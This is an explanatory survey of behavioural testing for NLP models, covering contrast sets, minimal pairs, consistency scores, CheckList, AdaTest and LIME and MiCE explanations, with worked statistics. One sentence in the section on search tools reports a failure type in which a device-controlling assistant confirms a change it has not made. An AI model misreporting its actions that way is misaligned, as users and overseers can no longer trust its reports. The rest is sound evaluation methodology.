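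In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 on questions with an added step, 53.2 on questions with a reversed meaning, such as "longest" for "shortest", and 47.3 where the editors had changed the order of events. The editors had noticed that questions about which event came first usually named the events in the same order as the paragraph. A model that had learned this pattern would do badly when the order changed, as this one did. But only about 25 of the sampled edits were of this kind, and they mixed changes to the question, the paragraph and the dates, so it is unclear from the score which change caused the errors.

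Gardner and colleagues report that the MATRES model handled changes in the order of mention (66.5%) better than changes to words such as "once" and "before" (60.0%). These percentages cover only roughly 200 and 100 edits, so the 6.5-point gap could easily be chance.

### Arithmetic for the parser

The most revealing result is for dependency parsing, where a program called a parser finds each word's grammatical parent. Gardner and colleagues chose sentences in which a prepositional phrase could belong to either a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase belongs to "talks", because the talks are with the commanders. If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". One annotator edited 150 such sentences, moving the correct attachment from verb to noun in half of them and from noun to verb in the other half.

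The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits, and got both right in 17.3% of the pairs. Before combining these figures, one has to know that they cover the same sentences. They do, because Gardner and colleagues give 64.7% as the score for the target prepositions in the unaltered sentences. The percentages correspond to 97, 69 and 26 pairs out of 150, which determines the remaining counts:

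| | Edit right | Edit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| **Original wrong** | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| **Total** | 69 | 81 | 150 |

If errors on the originals and on the edits were independent, consistency would be the product of the two scores:

$$0.647 \times 0.460 \approx 0.298$$

The share of pairs in which the parser got both sentences right could not fall below 10.7%, because 97 correct originals and 69 correct edits must overlap in at least 16 of 150 pairs. The observed 17.3% is much closer to this minimum than to the 29.8% expected if the two results were independent. It is more than six standard deviations below that expected value, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Choosing between the verb and the noun by coin toss would have gotten both sentences right in 25% of pairs.

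A parser that always kept the same attachment, regardless of the phrase, would get exactly one sentence right in every pair. This parser got exactly one right in 114 pairs (76%), whereas independent errors would have produced about 77 such pairs. If it chose only between the verb and the noun, it kept its attachment in those 114 pairs, switched correctly in 26 and switched the wrong way in 10. The true counts may differ a little because a parser can also choose a third word. Gardner and colleagues write that the parser is "almost always unable to change its attachment", which slightly overstates the result, since it switched correctly in about one pair in six.

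They suggest that the parser decides from the three words before the noun phrase. In "demanded talks with", it chooses whichever of "demanded" and "talks" is more strongly associated with "with". The two test scores support this. A parser that always preferred nouns would have scored 50% on both halves of the test, because the annotator had balanced them. A parser that relied on associations learned from ordinary text should do better on sentences people actually wrote than on edits that reverse the attachment. If this parser had used only those associations, it would have scored 35.3% on the edits. It scored 46.0%, so the rest of the phrase probably has some influence.

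This inference about how the parser works comes entirely from its outputs. It is more specific than "the parser often gets this wrong" because it identifies words that should affect the attachment and mostly don't. A more direct test would keep "demanded talks with" fixed, insert many different noun phrases and count how often the attachment changes. That test would not need gold labels, but it would not show what computation inside the parser gives those three words so much weight.

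Gardner and colleagues also compare the 17.3% with the 95.7% that the same type of parser scored on the Penn Treebank. The comparison is not quite fair, since the 95.7% covers every word, and most words are easy to attach. On the treebanks that supplied the test sentences, their parser scored 79.0% for prepositions in general under the measure used here. It already did much worse than that on the 150 selected sentences before anyone edited them.

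The same calculation does not work for IMDb. If the original score of 93.8% and the contrast score of 84.2% came from the same pairs, consistency would be at least 78.0%, but Gardner and colleagues report 77.8%. The original score must come from a slightly different collection of reviews, so we cannot tell from these three figures whether BERT tended to keep its label.

### What a pass proves

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that only failing one shows something about the model. A contrast set is by definition a sample from the local decision boundary, so one wrong answer is enough to show that the model departs from that boundary. If every answer is right, the model may still make errors on inputs outside the set. Contrast consistency is therefore an upper limit on the share of test items around which the model is right everywhere.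 For the parser, that share is at most 17.3%, provided the annotator's labels are correct.

If an edit changes the right answer, though, passing the set rules out any decision rule that ignores the edited part. A parser that looked only at "demanded talks with" could not pass any set, because its answer would never change. In NLVR2, some edits replace a photograph and leave the sentence alone, so a model that reads only the sentence must fail whenever the right answer changes. Passing does not show that the model uses the edited part in the intended way. For example, the keyword classifier from Mueller's slides would label both "The movie was great." and "The movie was bad." correctly.

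The experts' choice of edits also affects the score. DROP's 54.2 is an average over three kinds of edit on which the model scored between 47.3 and 67.5, so a different mix would have produced a different score. The choice is especially open for BoolQ, because its questions came from people using Google, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that it was not designed to test a clear set of phenomena. For the parser, the annotator could alter only a small fraction of the sentences in the desired way, and those may not be typical even of ambiguous sentences.

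For similar reasons, the drops do not rank the datasets by how badly models had learned them. The DROP model lost 25.7 points, a third of its original score, while the MC-TACO model lost 24.0 points, nearly two thirds of its original score. Consistency is also harder to achieve on larger contrast sets. A BoolQ model has to get almost six items right on average, counting the original, while an IMDb model has to get two right, so BoolQ's 59.0% may be a better result than IMDb's 77.8%. Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers across datasets. They are more useful for comparing two models on the same contrast sets.

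### Minimal pairs

Linguists used small contrasts long before NLP researchers did. In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". This pair shows that the difference between p and b matters in English. To test language models, researchers instead use pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) credits Marvin and Linzen with introducing this approach to language model evaluation in 2018. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, followed in 2020 with 67,000 pairs in 67 datasets, each covering one kind of contrast.

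The model does not have to label anything. Testers add up the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n} \log p(t_n \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

The model gets the pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher total probability. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so an unusual topic lowers the probability of both. Comparing them is therefore a better guide to grammaticality than the probability of one sentence alone.

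BLiMP's pairs resemble contrast sets but differ in how they are built and scored. BLiMP consists of newly generated sentences, whereas Gardner and colleagues edited items from existing test sets. A model passes a BLiMP pair by making one correct comparison, so guessing scores 50%. To pass a contrast set, it has to label each item correctly, so guessing on a set of two yes-or-no items scores 25%.

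*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) extends minimal pairs from grammar to meaning. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", a reader knows that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa. The test checks whether a model gives that continuation a higher probability than its reverse, then repeats the comparison with the names swapped so that a preference for one name or position cannot produce a good score. The benchmark has about 43,000 pairs covering nine constructions, including "let alone". Models reached high scores on BLiMP early in training but improved only gradually on CxMP. Open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some constructions, while GPT-5 got most of them right. However, a version of GPT-5 also wrote the example sentences, which could have made them easier for GPT-5. In a human check of 896 items, the majority vote matched the intended answer 96.65% of the time,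 so the labels are mostly sound.

### Language models as judges of the pairs

Checking such pairs takes many native speakers, and using a language model instead would be much cheaper. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tests the effect of doing this on 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. In 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones, no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that the benchmark labels acceptable. For example, only half chose "James is pleasant to flee from" over "James is apt to flee from", although BLiMP labels the first sentence as the acceptable one.

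Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, then judged the same pairs. Asked to choose the better sentence, they agreed with the majority of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of the BLiMP pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people had rejected, while a single person caught 47%. The high agreement means little because only 5.5% of the labels were doubtful, so a judge who approved every pair without reading it would have agreed with people about 94% of the time.

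The models also flagged pairs that people had no trouble with, and these were not a random selection. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models on the pairs that most people supported, and compared their accuracy on flagged and unflagged pairs:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on flagged pairs} - \text{accuracy on the others}$$

$\Delta$ averaged −18.9 points for the filter chosen in advance, in which Gemini rated each sentence separately. $\Delta$ was negative for every combination of tested model and judging method. In one French pair, 92% of people preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for a painter's materials. All the judging methods flagged the pair as faulty, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the sentence most people chose. Deleting every pair that Gemini flagged raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random had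 no effect.

Some of this would happen with human judges too. Pairs that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs that a majority of three people flagged were 21.7 points harder, so Gemini's filter was no more biased than the three-person panel by this measure. Asking the models to choose between the sentences produced larger gaps than the panel did. Models scored 3.4 points higher on the French pairs when Gemini did the filtering than when people did, but in English there was no difference. A repeat in Dutch found the gap again, though smaller (−13.4), and no difference between the two filtered versions.

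Tang and Qu suggest that the judges and the tested models learned from similar text and therefore treat the same sentences as unnatural. They did not test this explanation directly, but it would extend Gardner and colleagues' objection to using models while writing a test. Keeping only items that a model gets wrong makes a test unusually hard for that model. Removing items that conflict with a model's own judgments makes the test easier for similar models and hides some of their real errors. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the distortion is in their absolute scores.

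### Consistency in current models

Researchers now apply consistency scores to much stronger models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but not the underlying logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

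The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five scored 100%, so they could produce the right answers but did not do so every time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest for consistency, at 92.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of the families.

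If a model got each answer right with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, it would pass a family with a probability of $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. This is somewhat reassuring for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a concentrated weakness is easier to find and avoid than random failure. The same calculation overestimated the parser's consistency because each edit reversed the right answer. Kelly and colleagues' score includes repeats of the same question, which a model will often answer the same way, so it is not comparable with the parser's consistency.

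The 85.8% also does not estimate how consistent these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Gardner and colleagues advised against this kind of selection, although without it the best models might have passed nearly everything. The questions were not trivial for people either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the five best models' single-attempt scores. Much of the test is also not about language. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

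A score that combines repeats and variants also cannot show which of them caused a failure. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the two. Four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-3 8B, answered questions from three datasets in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples per wording. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, two of Qwen's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording had a larger effect than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, so repeating a question in the same wording would miss much of the inconsistency. Rewording keeps the right answer the same, however, so a model that had memorised that answer would still look consistent. To detect this, a tester would have to edit the question so that the memorised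 answer became wrong.

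## CheckList applied to commercial sentiment analysers

Testers using CheckList list the things a language system should be able to do and write sentences to test each one, rather than starting from the items of an existing dataset, as contrast sets do. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can test commercial products whose makers don't disclose the model or its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test three paid sentiment services (Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend), as well as BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the film reviews of SST-2.

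### Capabilities and test types

A tester using CheckList fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, named entities such as people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic.

The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known labels, modelled on the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of software. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. Here is one of each for a sentiment classifier:

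| Type | Capability | Input | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negation | "I didn't love the food." | it gives any label except negative |
| Invariance | Named entities | A tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, then the same tweet with "Canada" | its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation | Vocabulary | A tweet saying "your service sucks", then the same tweet with "You are lame." added | its score becomes more positive by more than 0.1 |

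The sentence about the food comes from a template, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." A program fills each slot from a word list and produces every combination, so the number of test cases is the product of the list lengths. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer template with three openings such as "I don't think", two irrelevant remarks, two pronouns, eight positive verbs, three determiners and three nouns. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 864 sentences, including "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight."

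### Testing without gold labels

Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. Instead of checking one output, they check whether the outputs for related inputs fit together. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form:

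$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

Whenever the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the inputs, the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$ should hold between the model's outputs. In the test with Cuba and Canada, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is that $x_2$ is $x_1$ with another country in it, and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is that $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, give or take the tolerance of 0.1. In the directional test, if $s(x)$ is the model's positive score for a tweet, the requirement is

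$$s(x + \text{"You are lame."}) \leq s(x) + 0.1$$

Neither condition includes the correct label for $x$, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run these tests on a large collection of unlabelled tweets to airlines. They still relied on human judgement, but applied it once to the rule instead of to every tweet. The rule can be wrong for some tweets. In a complaint about travel bans, for example, changing the country might well affect the sentiment.

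Cho and colleagues measured how often such rules flag errors that aren't real. They ran about 560,000 tests, based on 36 relations, on GPT-4 and two open models. They found violations in 18% of cases on average, and in 14% for GPT-4. When they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real errors.

These tests also miss errors. A classifier that gave every text the same label and score would pass every invariance test. It would also pass the directional test above, because its score would never rise. In about a quarter of Cho and colleagues' cases, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in the small model Qwen3.5-9B. At one level of difficulty, the model gave the same answer to equivalent versions of a problem 75.3% of the time, but across all levels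 its agreement was no better than chance on average. Testers therefore also need minimum functionality tests, which do require labels.

### Results from 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. The table gives failure rates in percent for some of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
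| Clear praise or criticism: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Neutral statement: "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a random web address or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add an insult | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
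| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated positive with a remark in between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

BERT and RoBERTa did so badly on neutral statements mainly because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, and the two models rarely gave probabilities in that range. The models did better than all three services on almost every test that did not depend on neutral answers. This surprised Ribeiro and colleagues, since the companies advertised their services for social media and regularly improved them, while the research models had been trained on film reviews.

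BERT's 84.8% failure rate on negation at the end and its 91.5% accuracy on SST-2 sentences containing a negation are consistent if such endings are uncommon in reviews. BERT got 8.5% of those SST-2 sentences wrong, so if it failed as often on real sentences with the negation at the end, they could make up at most 10% of the total (0.085 ÷ 0.848). The test was also lenient because it accepted neutral answers, so BERT failed only when it assigned "positive" a probability of one third or lower.

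### Splitting up a failure rate

A failure rate shows that a model has a problem with a type of sentence. Templates can sometimes show what the problem is, because testers can change one slot and keep the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a larger BERT model trained to answer questions about a short text. The text had the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is." and the question was "Who is a doctor?" They varied the profession and which of the two people was a man. The model chose the wrong person this often:

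| Profession | The man does not have the job | The woman does not have the job |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

Trouble with negation could explain the average failure rate of 39%, but not the differences between the four cells, which all use the same grammar. A model that ignored "not" and picked the first name would be wrong in every cell, while one that matched jobs to genders would be wrong only in the cells with 89.1% and 60.5%. The model's errors are close to the second pattern, so its answers must depend heavily on the combination of gender and profession. This is a causal claim about the model's behaviour, and the evidence for it is good although nobody examined the hidden states. It accounts for the errors better than "fails on negation" does, but it does not explain how the model computes the association.

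### Two studies with users

Microsoft's sentiment team spent about five hours testing its own model with CheckList. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test collections, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs over the years. With help from Ribeiro and colleagues, the team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. The team found many bugs it had not known about and came up with tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not thought of, including tests of hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation like "I wish it was good". Without a count of the bugs or a comparison group, it is unclear how many the team would have found in five hours by other means.

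The other study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six received descriptions of the capabilities, and six also received templates and a tool that suggests words for the slots. They wrote only minimum functionality tests. The figures are averages per person:

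| | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found on a five-point scale, and those rated three or higher count as serious. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again, and the overall results were nearly identical.

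Most of the improvement came with the list of capabilities. Adding templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40 but raised the number of serious bugs found by only 0.7, which is less than the variation reported for either group. Being prompted to think about negation or pronouns seems to have helped more than having many more test sentences. Participants gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 when asked whether the session had helped them learn about the model. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, such ratings can show that what they learned was plausible, but not that it was faithful.

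### Changed names and the case against probes

Ribeiro and colleagues argued from their results that probes do not show users how a finished model will handle a phenomenon in its task. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues had found that a classifier trained on BERT's hidden states could identify types of named entity, such as people and places, with a score of 96.7%. Yet BERT models trained to classify sentiment or detect duplicate questions gave different answers when testers changed the names.

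The general point is sound, and it agrees with the evidence that a model can encode a property without using it. But the comparison does not show that the probe's result was wrong or that the trained models ignore entity types. The probe used BERT before its training on these tasks, and that training may have changed BERT's hidden states. The two measurements also concern different abilities, since a model could represent that Cuba and Canada are both countries and still have learned from its training data that one of them tends to appear in complaints.

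The name tests are also less specific to names than they seem, because BERT was apparently sensitive to small changes in general. Its sentiment label changed for 7.6% of tweets when testers changed a location, 6.6% when they changed a person's name, and 10.2% when they replaced neutral words, such as "the" with "our". When BERT judged whether two questions were duplicates, changing the same name in both altered 11.8% of its answers, while a single typo altered 18.2%.

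Better evidence comes from pairs in which testers changed a name in only one question, so the two questions were no longer about the same person or place. BERT got 35.1% of these wrong. To find out whether these errors are related to how BERT encodes entity types, researchers would have to probe the trained model on the same questions, remove the entity type from its hidden states and see whether it makes more of them.

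### What a pass leaves open

A model that passes a CheckList test may still lack the capability, just as one that passes a contrast set may still go wrong nearby. All three services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman." as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". (BERT did fail them. It always answered "negative" when the sentence said "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian".)

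*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) started from similar tests and soon found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. In CheckList's tests, the service had failed no cases of one kind of negated praise and only 4% of a test that included clearly positive sentences. New testers found many failures on both topics. The service labelled "I didn't think the food was that good" as positive and "I really like this place" as neutral, although it got "I really liked this place" right. Microsoft may have changed the service in the meantime, but these sentences are so ordinary that the low failure rates were probably due largely to the templates' narrow range.

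For the same reason, a high failure rate on a template does not estimate how often customers will see the error. Google's 54.2% failure rate on negated negatives is an average over sentences built from the testers' lists of adjectives and nouns, not over sentences from real reviews. An automatic classifier used by Xing and colleagues rated none of the sentences built this way as high quality and 19% as low quality, compared with 8% high and 6% low for SST-2. Invariance and directional tests partly avoid this problem, since testers can apply them to real tweets.

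The method also requires testers to think of a failure before they can test for it, and writing the tests takes time. Xing and colleagues cite an estimate that one person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates, which cover only one or two capabilities.

### Tools that search for failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, AdaTest, gives much of this work to a language model, GPT-3, which writes new tests similar to those a person has already accepted. AdaTest runs them on the model under test and shows the person the ones that model fails or nearly fails. The person throws out invalid tests, and GPT-3 uses the rest as examples for the next round. One user testing Microsoft's service began with "This is not good", which the service rated 0% likely to be positive. A few rounds later the user had reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service rated 94% likely to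 be positive.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. This rate measures how productive the search is. The number of failures does not show how often a model fails in general, because AdaTest looks for sentences that the particular model gets wrong.

The same tool can also check fixes to a model. When Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a RoBERTa classifier on corrected examples of neutral sentences about immigration, it began to label strong opinions about immigration as neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of testing exposed this shortcut, and further training removed it. Training on data from CheckList templates often fixed one problem and caused others, much as happened with passives when BERT was given extra training on HANS-like sentences.

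Later tools follow the same approach or automate more of it. AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), shows testers which topics they have covered and suggests new ones. In the example audit, a sentiment classifier failed four of six tests about sanitation work because it treated the jobs themselves as negative. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses automated search to test assistants that control devices, and sorts the failures into six types that an expert judged realistic. In one type, the assistant confirms a change it has not made.

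Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, do without a list of topics altogether. Their method looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another:

1. Take about 80 million words of running text, including web pages, books, code and academic papers. For each word, combine 768 numbers that represent it in context with the probabilities that the two models gave it.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these lists. This is a neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a small selection of features, here about 50 out of 3,000.
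3. For each feature, collect up to 50 words on which it is strongest. Keep the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7.
4. Have another language model describe what the words have in common, and discard groups that make no sense.

Among versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, models with 13 billion parameters predicted archaic spelling and dialect better than those with 7 billion, and models trained further for chat were better on some features of dialogue. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 predicted the text as a whole almost equally well, but differed on particular kinds of formatting and grammar.

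BehaviorBox uses sparse autoencoders to find features that describe the text, although they are best known as a tool for interpreting a model's hidden states. The 768 numbers come from a third model, Longformer, and the two models being compared contribute only their output probabilities. The features therefore describe where the two models differ but don't explain why. Some of the differences may shrink on new text, since Tjuatja and Neubig search thousands of features and select the largest gaps in the text they trained on. They present the findings as hypotheses for people to test with tools like CheckList.

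### Newer models on simple tests

Xing and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on hand-written sentiment templates in the style of CheckList. GPT-3.5 failed 1.9% of the cases and GPT-4o failed 2.2%, while Llama 3 70B failed 18.0% and Llama 3 8B failed 18.7%. On the same suite, BERT failed 13.3% and RoBERTa failed 4.8%. The larger Llama model probably understands simple sentences at least as well as BERT, so its score may partly reflect how it responded to the prompt. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, GPT-4o failed 6.5% of the cases and GPT-3.5 failed 25.2%.

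GPT-4o's failure rate on sentiment rose to 37.4% when Xing and colleagues expanded the templates with their tool. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the tool adds misspellings and deliberate attacks, and drops every case that five older classifiers all get right. It also swaps words for related ones, which can make the original label wrong. In their example, "This is a delicious food." becomes "This is an acceptable food."

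Developers of tests for current models still use the principle behind minimum functionality tests. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in Humanity's First Exam to test a single ability, so that an error would show which ability had failed. They first tried broader categories on 500 trial questions, but a single question often required several skills, so they divided the categories into 23 narrower ones.

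Simple test cases can miss weaknesses that appear only at greater length. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5 on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. On chains of up to 128, GPT-5 got at least 94% of the original problems right. At 1,024, its accuracy fell to 76%, and it gave the same answer to equivalent versions of a problem only 67% of the time. It would have scored almost perfectly on a batch of short template sentences about the same relations.

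## Small edits to a text used both as explanations and as tests

Contrast sets and CheckList's invariance tests both change a text slightly and check what happens to the model's answer. Several well-known explanation methods do the same. An early one was LIME, which was developed by three of CheckList's four authors and showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on header words.

### How LIME works

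LIME explains one prediction at a time. For a text, it takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, using no more than a set number of words.

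The linear model $g$ is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a copy with some words removed, $z'$ is the list of words that remain, $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability, $D$ is the distance between the two texts, and $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls as that distance grows. The weights of the words in $g$ are the explanation.

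In an invented example, a classifier gives "The food is not poor." a 90% chance of being positive. The probability falls to 10% without "not", 30% without "poor" and 50% without either. If these four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a weight of +0.3 and "poor" a weight of +0.1. "Poor" raises the probability by 60 points when "not" is there and lowers it by 40 points when it isn't, but a user would read its weight as weak evidence of praise. The linear model also predicts 65% for the original sentence instead of 90%.

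In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is this irregular close to the text. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the copies and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's explanations have several sources of uncertainty, which users tend not to see. Deleting words also leaves fragments such as "The is not", and we may learn little from them about how the classifier handles real sentences.

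### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, replace words instead of only deleting them. They start from a finding in philosophy and psychology that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose someone asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is the drawer. The answer isn't the bed because a pillow case there would be in use, and it isn't the laundry hamper because one there would be dirty. Each alternative needs its own explanation, which a small edit to the question can express, such as changing "clean" to "dirty" for the hamper.

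MiCE looks for edits like this. If a classifier $f$ predicts $y_p$ for a text $x$, and the user wants to know why it did not predict $y_c$, MiCE searches for an edit $e$ such that

$$f(e(x)) = y_c$$

MiCE first trains T5, a language model that fills gaps in text, as its editor. It hides between 20% and 55% of the tokens in each text it takes from the classifier's training data. It chooses the tokens with the largest gradients, meaning those where a slight change in the embedding would most affect the classifier's score for a label. T5 receives the label and the remaining text, and learns to restore the hidden tokens.

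To explain a new prediction, MiCE hides the most influential tokens in the text, gives the editor the label $y_c$ and has it fill the gaps in 15 ways. It uses a binary search to find how much of the text to hide, keeps the three most promising versions, and edits them again for up to three rounds. It stops when the classifier predicts $y_c$. MiCE needs gradients, so it can't explain a commercial service that returns only answers, but LIME and CheckList can both work with one.

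Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on RoBERTa classifiers for three tasks. The flip rate is the share of texts for which MiCE found an edit that made the classifier predict $y_c$. Fluency measures how well T5 predicts the words of the edited text compared with those of the original, and a value of 1 means it predicts both equally well.

| Dataset | Task | Classifier's accuracy | Flip rate | Words changed | Fluency |
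|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Label a film review positive or negative | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroups | Sort posts into six topics | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice questions about a text | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

An editor can easily get a high flip rate by rewriting much of the text. T5 without the extra training also flipped 99.5% of the IMDb reviews, but it changed 36.0% of the words. Edit size is therefore the better measure of what MiCE adds. Ross and colleagues can't guarantee that an edit is minimal, though, since part of it might have been enough to change the prediction.

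They also compared MiCE's edits with the human edits in Gardner and colleagues' contrast set for IMDb, using the 76 reviews where the human edit changed the classifier's prediction. People changed 14.9% of the words on average and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE edited only about 30% of the original words that people edited. For each review, either edit was enough to change the prediction, so neither identifies the only reason for it.

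### Ratings and a planted phrase

One IMDb review praised the acting and the characters and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" and left the praise unchanged, and the prediction became negative. Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. To make a prediction negative, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than expected from their frequency in the reviews. To make it positive, MiCE removed "4/10" and inserted "10".

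They conclude that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. The edits show that a rating can outweigh the rest of the text in some reviews, but the sample includes only reviews whose prediction a tiny edit could flip, so it overrepresents such cases. One could measure how common this is by changing the rating in every review that has one and counting how often the prediction changes to match.

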